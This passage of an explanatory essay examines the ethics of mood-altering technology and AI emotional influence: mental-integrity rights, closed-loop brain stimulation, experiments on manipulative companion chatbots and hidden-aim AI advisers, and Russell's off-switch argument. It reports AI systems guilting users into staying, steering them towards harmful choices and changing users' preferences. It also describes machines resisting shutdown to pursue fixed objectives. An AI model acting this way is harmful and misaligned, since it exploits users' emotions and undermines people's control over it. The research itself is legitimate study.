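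They also argue that, for consistency, anyone who accepts rights over the body should accept rights over the mind. If people have rights over their bodies because they own themselves, they should have rights over their minds, which are at least as much a part of them. Rights over the body should also extend to the mind if they exist to protect autonomy, since hypnotising someone against her will can take away control of her life as surely as an assault can.

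The term "mental integrity" has more than one meaning. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno, who proposed new human rights for the age of neurotechnology in 2017, use it for a right against mental harm. They put protection from neurotechnology used without consent under a separate right to "cognitive liberty". If the current on Tuesday only helped Ana, it infringed her right to mental integrity as Douglas and Forsberg describe it, but perhaps not as Ienca and Andorno do. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* notes that the European Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees respect for mental integrity but doesn't explain what it is.

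### What would violate the right

People constantly influence one another's minds, so the right needs limits. Douglas and Forsberg suggest two, again by comparison with the body. The effect must be significant, so waving a hand near someone's arm and making the hairs quiver doesn't violate her bodily integrity. The means also matter. Making someone retch by telling her a disgusting story doesn't violate it, but making her retch by spiking her drink does.

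Thomas Douglas has since proposed a way to identify the wrong kind of means. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026), he thinks the right protects people against actions that significantly alter their mental states through processes that don't respond to the reasons for or against the change. An argument for cheerfulness should stop working on Ana once she learns that its premises are false, but the current would cheer her up whether or not she had anything to be cheerful about.

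This test draws the line in a different place from Bublitz and Merkel's distinction. In *Protecting Minds*, Douglas argues that subliminal images and the loot boxes in computer games, which use random rewards to condition players, can infringe the right even though they work through the eyes. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* goes further, analysing the right as one to form attitudes in the light of reasons. On that view, influencing someone's thinking is fully permissible only if the influencer tries to engage her rational faculties, so a good deal of ordinary advertising is not fully permissible.

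The significance of an interference may depend on how important the altered mental state was. In The Page 99 Test's *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"* (2026), Douglas says a state can be important because much else depends on it, like trust in the scientific method, or because the person treats it as important, like an attachment to a friend who died long ago. If a drug in your coffee lifts your gloom, and you then develop a passion for model trains, how wrong the interference was depends on how much the gloom mattered. Douglas is unsure whether knock-on effects like the new passion also count.

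Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel object that a right to mental integrity is superfluous, because familiar rights already explain these wrongs, and too demanding, because people are generally free to influence one another's minds. Aas replies in *In defence of mental integrity* that an integrity right protects a boundary that keeps an underlying system working as a whole, and that crossing the boundary without consent need not always be a trespass. This partly answers the charge that the right is too demanding, but it still requires an account of which crossings are innocent. The example of the housemate with the magnets is a better answer to the charge that the right is superfluous, since she touches nothing and does no damage.

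### The case for parity

Levy's parity principle states that the means of changing a mind are irrelevant to the moral status of the change, and that what matters is how it affects the person. Heinrichs quotes a strong and a weak version from Levy's earlier book. The strong version relies on the extended mind thesis, the idea that a mind can include things outside the skull. The standard example is Otto, a man with a failing memory who looks things up in a notebook as other people recall them. With the step that Heinrichs says is missing, the argument is:

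1. A person's mind extends into the external things she thinks with, such as Otto's notebook.
2. Everything that contributes to the working of a mind has the same moral value, including the same claim to protection.
3. So altering those external things is, other things being equal, morally on a par with altering the brain.

Heinrichs supplied the second premise, but he doubts it. He asks whether covering up the paper on which you are doing sums is on a par with using magnetic stimulation to disable the part of your brain that calculates. It doesn't seem to be, even if both stop you for the same minute, perhaps because you can't replace your brain as you can the paper. *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (2014) also rejects the strong version and substantially modifies the weak one.

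The weak version doesn't depend on the extended mind thesis. It holds that altering external things is on a par with altering the brain exactly to the extent that our reasons for worrying about altering the brain also apply to altering those things. In *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis*, Levy makes a similarly limited argument against the idea that changing someone's brain is worse merely because the change happens inside her head.

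Bublitz and Merkel could accept much of this. If covert stimulation is objectionable because it deprives Ana of control, the same objection applies to a subliminal image that deprives her of as much control, but not to Monday's conversation. Under the weak version, people should look for the reason behind their unease and apply it consistently. Most covert stimulation is still worse than most conversation by that standard.

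### Thirst in the cafeteria

A different argument for parity starts from defences of nudging. Levy argues that nudges give people reasons. The philosopher Andreas Schmidt argues that the mental shortcuts nudges rely on can be rational, because they reliably help people achieve their ends in their environment. In 2022 Douglas argued that if these defences succeed, they also apply to some interventions on the brain.

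His example is a prison cafeteria so cool that the prisoners drink too little. The staff spray the air with a hormone that the body itself produces when it is dehydrated, and some prisoners take a cup of water they would otherwise have left. They can see the spray, and the staff have told them what it is for, but they have nowhere else to eat. Compare a cafeteria that puts the healthiest food at eye level and is equally open about it. The argument goes:

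1. A nudge treats people as rational agents if it works through processes that serve their ends, and gives them a reason to which they are sensitive.
2. Thirst is a process that usually serves people's ends, and the hormone makes it serve them better in a cool room.
3. The staff spray the hormone because the prisoners have a reason to drink, and if it works best on those who are most dehydrated, the prisoners' response is sensitive to that reason.
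4. So if nudges of this kind treat people as rational agents, the spray can too.

Douglas doubts that the spray treats the prisoners as rational, and he doesn't conclude that it is acceptable. He challenges defenders of nudging to explain why their arguments don't excuse it.

The third premise is the easiest to dispute. A response can track a fact without anyone having given the person a reason, as when pupils narrow in bright light. But this objection also counts against many nudges, since diners who reach for the food in front of them may not know why it is there. Defenders of nudging could reply that a nudge only replaces one influence with another of the same kind, because some food has to be at eye level. Douglas argues in *The Mere Substitution Defence of nudging works for neurointerventions too* that this defence would also excuse a neurochemical intervention that seems plainly wrong.

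Because the argument links the two practices, someone confident that spraying hormones into the air is wrong can become more suspicious of nudges that work unnoticed, instead of more relaxed about the spray. Douglas's own book takes a similar position when it extends the right against mental interference to loot boxes.

### Music that responds to the brain

Some systems read the brain directly but influence it through the senses. An affective brain-computer interface detects emotional states from brain signals and may also try to change them. Steinert and Friedrich describe one, built by Daly and colleagues, that estimated the listener's emotional state and played music to shift it, for example from neutral to happy or from excited to calm. Ehrlich and colleagues also used music this way, in a closed loop with the listener's brain.

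The music is an indirect influence by Bublitz and Merkel's definition, since the listener hears it. Douglas's test could give a different result, because a cheerful tune can lift a listener's mood whether or not she has anything to be cheerful about. If the change is significant and she hasn't agreed to it, the music might infringe her right. Yet few people would say a café wrongs its customers by playing cheerful music, probably because the effect is small and the customers can hear what is causing it.

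A closed loop weakens that second protection. Someone who notices that a song in a café is making her sentimental can shrug it off, and no one there will notice. A system that reads her brain can detect that the song has failed and keep trying others until something works. She has control over each song but much less over the outcome. The current in Tuesday's earbuds might be easier to resist than such a system if it came in a single fixed dose with a warning.

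Steinert and Friedrich raise a related worry about homes that adjust themselves. If an apartment dims its lights whenever its occupant is angry, it is unclear how far she is calming herself down. That matters little if she set the lights up to help with her temper. If her landlord set them up to stop her complaining about the heating, he would be manipulating her and she would have every right to be furious, even though the lights affect her through her eyes and don't alter her brain directly.

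### Closed-loop stimulation for depression

The same loop can act on the brain with electricity. Steinert and Friedrich describe a proposed "emotional prosthesis" for people with emotional disorders, which would connect an emotion decoder to a deep brain stimulator. An electric current in the amygdala, a region deep in the brain, can produce fear or happiness. According to Kamienski's *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, doctors already use implants that combine AI with closed-loop stimulation to treat conditions including depression that resists other treatment.

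Patients who choose such a device want relief from an illness that already affects their minds without their consent. Agreeing to the device removes the main objection to direct stimulation, but that consent may not cover everything the device does. Kamienski reports that a psychiatrist compared such implants to an electric bicycle, which helps when the rider struggles. Kamienski objects that the implant's user isn't fully aware of when or how it is helping. A patient can therefore agree to the device without understanding its influence from moment to moment.

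Altering the brain directly seems less troubling when the device prevents something the patient would never want, such as a seizure, than when it acts on feelings that are sometimes appropriate. Suppose Lena's implant treats her depression by responding to signs of low mood, and her mother dies. If the device can't distinguish grief from a relapse, it will intervene most strongly when she has most reason to be sad. A constant current might also dull her grief, but it would not respond to it. Mourning is not part of the illness she agreed to have treated.

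In interviews that Steinert and Friedrich cite, some participants in trials of deep brain stimulation voiced a similar concern, that the technology could produce inauthentic emotions and undermine their sense of self. Feelings often clash with a person's judgment even without an implant, as when someone who believes that flying is safe is terrified on a plane. An implant adds doubt about where a feeling came from. A person whose friend has cheered her up usually knows why she feels better, but a patient with an implant who suddenly feels hopeful may wonder whether her life is improving or the device has just switched on. Steinert and Friedrich think that not knowing could be very disturbing.

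### Ana's mood

Version D doesn't require surgery. Douglas and Forsberg note that stimulation through the scalp can already affect mood. If the earbuds do this without Ana's consent, the company wrongs her even if she has a pleasant evening. It could easily have asked, and it changed her feelings by a process that did not depend on whether she had reason to feel better and gave her no chance to object. The wrong is greater than on Monday, when she could have argued with the assistant or ended the conversation.

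How much greater depends on what the current took away. Lifting an ordinary bad mood for an hour is a small interference, though still a wrong. If Ana was sad because a friend had died, the company removed something that mattered to her. Version B could still be worse than version D if the sales pitch exploits her loneliness and costs her a month's wages, while the current only gives her an hour of unrequested cheerfulness. Levy is right here that the route alone doesn't determine which is worse. The company could also combine the two by raising her mood and then presenting the offer. *Enslaving Minds* quotes Bublitz's warning that neurotechnologies can give one party an unusual degree of control over another, which it may then exploit.

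If Ana has consented, the stimulation doesn't violate her mental integrity, and it can support her autonomy as a coffee or a walk can. But if she agreed to have her low moods lifted, her consent doesn't let the company choose a mood in which she is more likely to renew her subscription. She must also be able to switch the stimulation off. And if the current has made her so contented that she would agree to anything, her continued approval is weak evidence, for the reasons Kiener and Douglas give in the case of the pianist who no longer cares about music. The company should therefore settle the important questions with her before it first turns the current on.

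Philosophers still disagree about whether the route of influence matters in itself. Imagine that Ana gets a warning before each pulse, can stop it as easily as she can interrupt a voice, and feels better only when she has reason to. A strict defender of parity would say that the pulse is then no more objectionable than the voice. Someone who thinks Ana owns her brain as she owns her house might answer that a pulse she didn't agree to is still trespass, even if she can stop it. Existing devices don't come close to meeting those conditions, so for now the disagreement makes little difference to what a company may do to her without asking.

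## What experiments show about emotional influence by AI

Few experiments have directly tested whether a company can make people more likely to accept an offer by waiting until they are lonely. Most of the evidence that AI can steer people comes from systems that adapt to lasting traits, such as personality or politics, or that use the same emotional tactic on everyone. Researchers have run only a handful of small trials on systems that respond to a momentary state, and those trials mostly measured whether users felt better, not whether the system had influenced their choices.

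The conclusions an experiment supports also depend on what it compares. Evidence that a chatbot's plea keeps people talking doesn't show that the plea would work better if the chatbot could read their moods, or that the people who stayed were worse off.

### Goodbyes that keep people talking

Companion apps often answer a goodbye with an emotional appeal to stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user in six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic to try to keep the user from leaving, ranging from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness companion called Flourish, never did this. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether developers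 wrote the tactics into the apps or the models picked them up in training.

They then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received one of six replies at random. They could then press a button to leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

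| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
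| Claim to need the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people talking longer than the neutral farewell did. The effects on the number of messages ranged from 0.43 to 1.31 standard deviations, which is moderate to very large by the standards of psychology. The hint was the most effective. People who read it rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply but were no more inclined to quit, so a company that monitored only cancellations would have no reason to drop it.

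Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages that the tactics provoked. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed, though guilt might matter more to someone who has used an AI companion for a year. Two of the researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In 75% of them the user repeated that they were leaving, so some of what the experiment counted as engagement was people trying again to leave. In 43% the user replied politely.

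The setting was artificial. Participants said goodbye because the experimenters told them to, so many may have had nowhere else to be. A repeat with 1,160 people found that the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, but both are too short to build much of a relationship. Losing a minute and a half also matters little unless it happens every night, which nobody has tested. The experiment does show that pleas of this kind can work on strangers, even without any estimate of how the user feels.

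Other fixed tactics have produced less clear results. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) varied a chatbot's personality while 360 people made decisions about giving to charity. The chatbot's influence was indirect, and the findings suggest that a chatbot may get more compliance by making people feel worse.

In the best-known experiment on emotional influence online, Facebook changed how many emotional posts about 689,000 users saw in their feeds for a week in 2012. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock reported in 2014 that people who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words in their own. The largest difference was about 0.02 standard deviations. Critics objected that the users had never specifically agreed to take part, and that counting words is a poor way to measure feelings, since someone whose friends seem gloomy may write less cheerfully out of tact.

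### Advisers with a hidden aim

Changing what someone decides is a larger effect than keeping them in a chat. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary problems to solve with an AI adviser. Some had to choose a purchase, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, and others had to choose how to handle an emotional difficulty, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying a product that showed signs of being a scam or blaming oneself for everything.

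Participants rated the options, talked to the adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again. Chance decided which of three advisers they got, all built on the same language model:

- The neutral adviser tried to help.
- The manipulative adviser had instructions to steer the user towards one particular harmful option. Its instructions promised 100 points for succeeding, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one.
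- The third adviser had the same aim and also a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

In financial decisions, people switched to a harmful option 61% of the time with the manipulative adviser and 28% with the neutral one. In emotional decisions, the figures were 42% and 13%. The paper's abstract gives the financial figures as 62% and 36%, which would make the effect somewhat smaller. Giving the adviser a list of tactics made no difference to how often people switched. A company would need no expertise in psychology to get these results, because a language model given a harmful goal can work out the methods without help.

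Few people noticed the manipulation, and at least three quarters of those who talked to either manipulative adviser found it helpful. When describing the financial decisions, 13% of those with the manipulative adviser and 29% of those whose adviser also had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. For the emotional decisions, 10% or fewer did. The adviser with the list relied mostly on making people feel good, especially about emotional problems, and rarely on guilt. This fits a definition of manipulation as careless influence better than one that requires pressure.

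The experiment can't show whether adapting to the user made the manipulation more effective. All three advisers had the user's personality scores, and the two manipulative ones were also instructed to reason about the user's emotions and weaknesses before each reply. No adviser had the hidden aim without this information. The decisions were also hypothetical, and people choosing an unbranded fitness tracker for an imaginary person with imaginary money have little reason to resist advice. But Sabour and colleagues excluded people with mental or physical health conditions, who might have been easier to influence.

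Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, looked at beliefs instead of choices. They introduced PUPPET, a classification of manipulative tactics and a set of 1,035 conversations between a chatbot and people in the United States and Britain. Each person picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the chatbot for five to ten turns. In some conditions the chatbot had a hidden aim, either harmful or benign, and in some it had a detailed profile of the user.

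Ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, in one direction or the other. This average is a poor measure of manipulation because it includes conversations in which the chatbot had no hidden aim. A better measure is the odds of moving towards the harmful belief, which were about twice as high when the aim was harmful. But not every such move was a mistake. For users who said they were lonely, the hidden aim was to make them dependent, and the statement they rated was that AI can provide emotional support. A comforting conversation with the chatbot would be some evidence that the statement is true.

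Shen and colleagues also tested whether existing tools for detecting manipulative language could predict how much a person's belief changed. Only one of the nine measures they tried correlated with the size of the change, and the correlation was weak (0.14, where 1 is a perfect correlation). This fits the finding that adding a list of tactics to a hidden aim had no further effect. A regulator who looked only for manipulative phrases would miss much of the influence and flag many conversations that changed nobody's mind.

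Both experiments measured people's views immediately after the conversation, so they don't show whether the change lasted until the next day, when a real buyer might still be able to return the fitness tracker.

### What a profile adds

Experiments on whether influence works better when it is tailored to a person's traits seem to conflict. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate social and political questions with either a human or the language model GPT-4. When the model had basic facts about its opponent, such as age, gender and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81% higher than in debates between humans. Without those facts, the model had no reliable advantage. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that personalising the arguments made them more persuasive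 by less than one percentage point. The model's training and instructions had a much larger effect.

The two results conflict less than they appear to, because they rest on different comparisons. Salvi's main figure compares a personalised AI with a human, whereas Hackenburg's compares a personalised AI with the same AI making generic arguments. If the generic arguments are already persuasive, personalisation can add less. Shen and colleagues similarly interpret the earlier work on political messages as showing mixed gains over generic messages that already persuade. The larger study was also much more likely to measure a small effect accurately. On present evidence, knowing a person's traits probably helps a little in political arguments and may help more in some settings.

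The best-known evidence from advertising is weak. In 2017, Sandra Matz and colleagues reported field experiments that matched Facebook advertisements to people's extraversion or openness, inferred from the pages they had liked. Matched advertisements got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or generic ones. The absolute effect was tiny, since one campaign reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. Critics also pointed out that Facebook's software had decided which users saw each advertisement, so the groups may have differed in ways unrelated to personality.

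Adding a person's profile also did little to help language models predict how a conversation would change that person's belief. In a study by Shen and colleagues, the best model's predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.46 without the profile and 0.45 with it. Most of the usable information was in the conversation itself. This suggests, but does not prove, that what someone says and feels at the time could be more useful to a persuader than their personality scores.

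### What a reading of the moment adds

A fair test of adapting to a person's momentary state would compare two systems that differ only in whether they adapt. The trial that came closest was *A machine learning-based ecological momentary intervention for mental health promotion in youth*. Software gave young people short mental health exercises during their daily lives, sometimes choosing the exercise by machine learning and sometimes at random. Because each person received both, the trial could isolate the effect of choosing by machine learning. This produced a small gain in how resilient people felt at the time but did not improve their mood. Participants also reported less distress at the end of the programme than at the start, but there was no comparison group that went without the programme, so it is unclear whether the exercises were the cause.

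In *MEM-STRESS*, Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026) had 60 adults talk about their stress with one of two chatbots every other day for four weeks. Both chatbots had access to earlier conversations, but one also had readings of sleep, heart rate and activity from a ring that the user wore. This chatbot compared the previous day's readings with what was normal for that person, so it was responding more to their recent state than to their state at that moment.

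Stress scores, out of 40, fell from 23.9 to 20.5 in the group with rings and from 22.4 to 21.6 in the other group. The estimated difference in improvement was 2.3 points, with an uncertainty range from 4.8 points in favour of the ring to 0.1 against it, so it may have been due to chance. The researchers didn't assign people to the groups at random, and those with rings started out more stressed, which left their scores more room to fall. Conversations with either chatbot improved mood by similar amounts.

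Among users whose chatbot had the ring's readings, 44% praised its personalisation, compared with 14% of the others. Those with the readings also wrote slightly more about their bodies, perhaps because the chatbot did. When one user felt bad about a few unproductive days, the chatbot pointed to signs of stress and poor recovery and said, "it makes sense that your mindset feels more fragile right now". That explanation may be kind and accurate, but it is a machine's account of someone's feelings, and some participants said the readings had been wrong about them. The designers had told the chatbot to put the user's own account first when it conflicted with the readings, which is the right rule if people are to remain the judges of how they feel.

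Shimgekar and colleagues cite a four-week workplace study whose result is the most telling for anyone worried about the use of these systems in sales. Some employees received prompts to do a stress exercise when sensors detected a suitable moment, and others received them on a schedule. People who got the sensor-timed prompts completed more exercises, but their stress didn't fall significantly more. That is disappointing for a wellness programme, but a shop that wanted only compliance would consider it a success.

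Several other projects feed a bodily or neural signal back into a system without yet answering the question:

- *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a language model that revises its answer when the reader's brain activity suggests dissatisfaction. The signal carries some information about whether readers are satisfied, but a more satisfying answer is not always a truer one.
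- *Towards Attention-Aware Large Language Models* (2025) sets out a plan to compare a model that adapts to brain activity and eye movements with one that does not, including on decisions with several factors to weigh.
- A protocol titled *Development and validation of a voice-based conversational artificial intelligence coaching agent* describes a coach for anxious athletes that measures tension in the voice. Its control group listens to a relaxation recording, so even a good result would not show whether measuring the tension had helped.
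- Jung (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Affective Chatbots for Online Learning*, found that 22 of 25 people favoured a chatbot that adapted its emotional support, under their partial control, over one that did not adapt. That is evidence of what people like.

Closed-loop brain implants, which adjust stimulation in response to a person's brain signals, are the most direct form of adaptation but have been tested on the fewest patients. The review *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders* found five studies of such implants for psychiatric disorders, each with one to five patients whose illnesses had resisted other treatment. Studies this small can show that a device is workable, but not how much of a patient's improvement comes from the adaptation. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* describes a depression trial that could show this, because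 each patient receives both closed-loop stimulation and stimulation on a fixed schedule, in random order and without knowing which is which.

Small samples are a particular problem in this field because mistakes in the state estimate dilute any effect. Take the invented sales assistant whose users accept 2% of offers at random times and 5% when they are lonely, and suppose they are lonely 10% of the time. They must then accept about 1.7% of offers at other times. If the assistant makes its offers whenever a detector raises an alarm, and 31% of the alarms are correct, as in the earlier example of the distress detector, the share of offers that succeed is:

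0.31 × 5% + 0.69 × 1.7% ≈ 2.7%

A perfect detector would raise acceptance from 2% to 5%, but this one raises it only to 2.7%. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment would need about 590 offers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the larger increase, and more than 7,000 for the same chance of detecting the smaller one. A trial with 60 people is very unlikely to detect such an effect. A company with millions of users could detect it in a day and would have no obligation to publish the finding.

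The lack of published evidence therefore doesn't show that adapting to moods is harmless, or that it works. It suggests that reading moods would help a system with today's detectors less than its designers might hope, unless the system could pick out the few moments when its reading was almost certainly right.

### A month with a chatbot

Single conversations can't show how talking to an AI every day affects someone. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of this question, run by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and analysed the results of 981 of them. They randomly assigned participants to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters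 or whatever they liked.

The differences between the groups were small. For the same amount of daily use, people who spoke to the chatbot ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people who typed, on a scale from 1 to 4. They were also 0.07 to 0.11 points less emotionally dependent on it, on a scale from 1 to 5. These advantages faded with heavier use. Personal conversations left people 0.03 points lonelier than free conversation did, but 0.06 points less dependent. The expressive voice did not create the strongest attachment, though one might expect it to.

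Heavier users were lonelier at the end, spent less time with other people, and were more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk. Some may have talked more because their month was going badly, and the trial can't separate this from harm caused by the chatbot. Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly across the whole trial. The trial can't show why, because it had no group without a chatbot, but Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as possible causes.

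Averages can also hide effects on a few people. In a companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed more than three million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. Most participants in the trial used the chatbot for about five minutes a day and began with almost no dependence on it. A product could have no measurable effect on people like them and still seriously harm the small group who rely on it most.

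The trial did not test whether adapting to emotions made a difference, because no group used a version of ChatGPT that ignored the user's tone.

### Benefits, and what trials leave out

People may also seek out emotional influence. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a lasting fall in distress after one session with a chatbot that helped people rethink their beliefs about a breakup. Of the 94 users who rated the session, 62% reported a sudden insight, compared with 19% of 109 people who only filled in a survey. A survey is a weak comparison, because talking to anyone about a breakup might help. Still, the chatbot was designed to change how people thought and felt, and they had reason to want that. It might look much like an adviser with a hidden aim if judged only by how much it changed them.

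To judge whether influence leaves someone worse off, experimenters have to supply a standard. Sabour and colleagues designed options that were bad by the imaginary buyer's own requirements, such as a subscription whose fees would eventually exceed the budget. Their result is therefore the clearest evidence of harm, though only in choices where participants had nothing to lose. De Freitas and colleagues showed that people stayed in the conversation without enjoying it more, which suggests they gained little.

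Hardly any studies have measured whether people become less able to choose for themselves. *Engagement-Supportive Mechanisms in Stress-Focused Digital Mental Health Interventions*, a review of adaptive stress tools, found that controlled studies of chatbots mostly report whether people finished the programme, liked it, trusted it, came to no harm and had fewer symptoms. These measures would show if a tool made its users ill, but not if it left them calm and healthy yet unable to decide anything without asking it. Researchers could test for this by taking the tool away for a week and observing how people handle decisions they used to make alone.

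### Coming to prefer the machine

The best evidence of a lasting change in what people want comes from a second analysis of the month-long trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Before and after the trial, participants said whom they would talk to about personal issues, and they could choose both an AI and a human. The share choosing an AI rose from 25% to 32%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82% to 77%. Among those who had discussed personal matters, the share choosing an AI rose from 32% to 43%, while it barely changed among those who had discussed impersonal ones.

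Participants were randomly assigned what to discuss, so the personal conversations probably caused much of the difference. However, only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled stayed in the analysis, and those who dropped out may have liked the chatbot less. The results also rely on people's statements about whom they would turn to, rather than records of whom they did turn to.

Across the two analyses, people who discussed personal matters scored lower on emotional dependence than those who talked about whatever they liked, yet their preferences shifted towards AI at least as much. Someone can come to prefer confiding in an AI without being distressed at the thought of losing it, so a company that checked only for dependence would miss that change.

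In two further experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their preference. Among the 944 people analyzed, 70% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a stranger. Talking to the AI made people more likely to choose an AI next time even if they had originally asked for a human. People rated the AI as better company than the stranger only if they had originally chosen it, although a language model rated the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not they had.

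Part of the shift looks like ordinary learning. People who talked to the AI came away with a much higher opinion of its ability to support them, by 0.91 standard deviations, and it is reasonable to choose something again after it turns out better than expected. But what they learned may not apply to the choice they face at home. An AI that supports people better than a stranger does in a five-minute text chat might still be a poor substitute for a friend who will remember the conversation next year.

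Users may also have learned from misleading evidence. In the month-long trial, users whose feelings the chatbot validated more often were more likely to prefer an AI at the end, with almost double the odds for each increase of one standard deviation in validation. This is only a correlation, and users who already liked the chatbot may have given it more feelings to validate. But validation is pleasant whether or not it helps, so a person who judges support by how it feels could come to prefer an AI that has not helped her. This is a reason to ask people about such a change before the chatbot might alter their preferences, as Carroll and colleagues suggest.

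## Russell's argument for human-compatible AI and the problem of changing preferences

People may rate a chatbot highly because it gave them what they wanted or because it changed what they want. Stuart Russell argues that the usual way of building AI systems gives them an incentive to change people, and he proposes an alternative. getAbstract's *Human-compatible AI* summarises his 2018 talk of the same name, and his book *Human Compatible*, published in October 2019, sets out the argument in full.

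### Machines with fixed objectives

In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine an objective and the machine looks for the best way to achieve it. But people can rarely write down everything they care about, and the machine may sacrifice whatever they left out. A more capable machine makes the problem worse, because it will find more strategies that its designers never considered. Preventing people from switching it off would also help it achieve the objective, since it can't do anything once it is off.

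Russell's main present-day example is the software that selects what people see on social media. Its usual objective is to maximise clicks. It can do this by showing people things they already like, or by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict. Russell thinks that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the software can get more clicks by making users more extreme. This can happen without anyone intending it, because software that learns from reward will alter its surroundings if that brings more reward, and here the surroundings include the user's mind.

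The incentive is easier to establish than its effects. In the book, Russell lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences of such software. In a later summary of his argument, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he says only that the software may be contributing to polarisation and extremism.

### Why uncertainty makes a machine ask

Russell would replace the fixed objective with three principles:

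1. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. At first, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its evidence about them ultimately comes from what people do.

Russell uses "preference" to mean which of two lives a person would choose to lead after watching a film of each, detailed enough to feel like living it. Preferences in this sense cover everything a person cares about, and a click or a purchase is only a clue to them.

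Uncertainty about preferences is what makes the machine defer to people. In Russell's example, an assistant called Robbie could book an expensive hotel for a woman called Harriet. As far as Robbie can tell, the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and +60 to her, with every value equally likely. Robbie has three options:

- Book at once, which is worth +10 on average.
- Drop the idea, which is worth 0.
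- Tell Harriet the plan and let her decide. There is a 40% chance that the hotel would be bad for her, in which case she says no and the result is 0. There is a 60% chance that it would be good for her, in which case she says yes and gains 30 on average. The option is therefore worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18.

Asking is the best option because Robbie can learn about Harriet's preferences from her answer. If Robbie were already certain of them, it would have no reason to ask. By the same reasoning, a machine that is uncertain about people's preferences has an incentive to let them switch it off.

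The result depends on Harriet choosing well. Russell accepts that a machine should defer less to someone who acts against her own interests, and says that a self-driving car shouldn't let a two-year-old passenger switch it off on a motorway. Extending his example shows how much this matters. Suppose Harriet makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whatever the hotel is worth to her. If she always chose wrongly, she would accept every bad hotel and refuse every good one, for an average of −8. The value of asking is then:

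(1 − *e*) × 18 + *e* × (−8) = 18 − 26*e*

This is more than the +10 from booking at once only if *e* is below about 31%. A state-adaptive assistant that estimated that Harriet was too upset to choose well could therefore calculate that it should stop asking her. If the estimate were wrong, the assistant would overrule someone who was able to decide. A machine built on Russell's principles needs to be uncertain about its reading of her mood as well as about her preferences.

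Russell's later summary also cites work showing that a machine will generally avoid changing things if it is uncertain of their value to people. A person's mood can be one of those things. If Robbie can't tell whether Harriet wants to be cheered up, it has a reason to ask her or leave her alone.

But a machine can become certain and still be wrong. Suppose Robbie assumes at first that a paperclip is worth between 25 and 75 cents to Harriet, when its real value to her is 12 cents. As evidence accumulates, Robbie will become increasingly confident that the answer is 25 cents, and will eventually stop consulting her. Russell notes that the same thing can happen if her preferences vary in a way its designers didn't allow for, such as between weekdays and weekends. A system that assumes one fixed set of preferences could make this mistake about anyone whose wishes vary with their mood.

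### Emotions as evidence

Russell thinks a helpful machine must understand emotions, because it learns from what people do and emotions drive much of what they do. In one of his examples, Harriet slaps ten-year-old Alice in a moment of anger and regrets it at once. A machine that ignored her anger might conclude that she enjoys hurting children. In another example, Harriet is angry because Alice won't do her homework, and the anger shows how much Harriet wants Alice to have a better chance in life than she had.

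To interpret such behaviour, a machine has to model what causes an emotion, how it develops and what the person does as a result. A manipulator needs the same knowledge. Russell himself describes some existing work on "detecting, predicting, and manipulating" emotional states as useful. Like the readings from Ana's earbuds, such a model can be used to help a person or to sell her things. Russell's safeguard therefore depends on the machine's aim, and it gives no protection against a company that builds the model and chooses a different aim.

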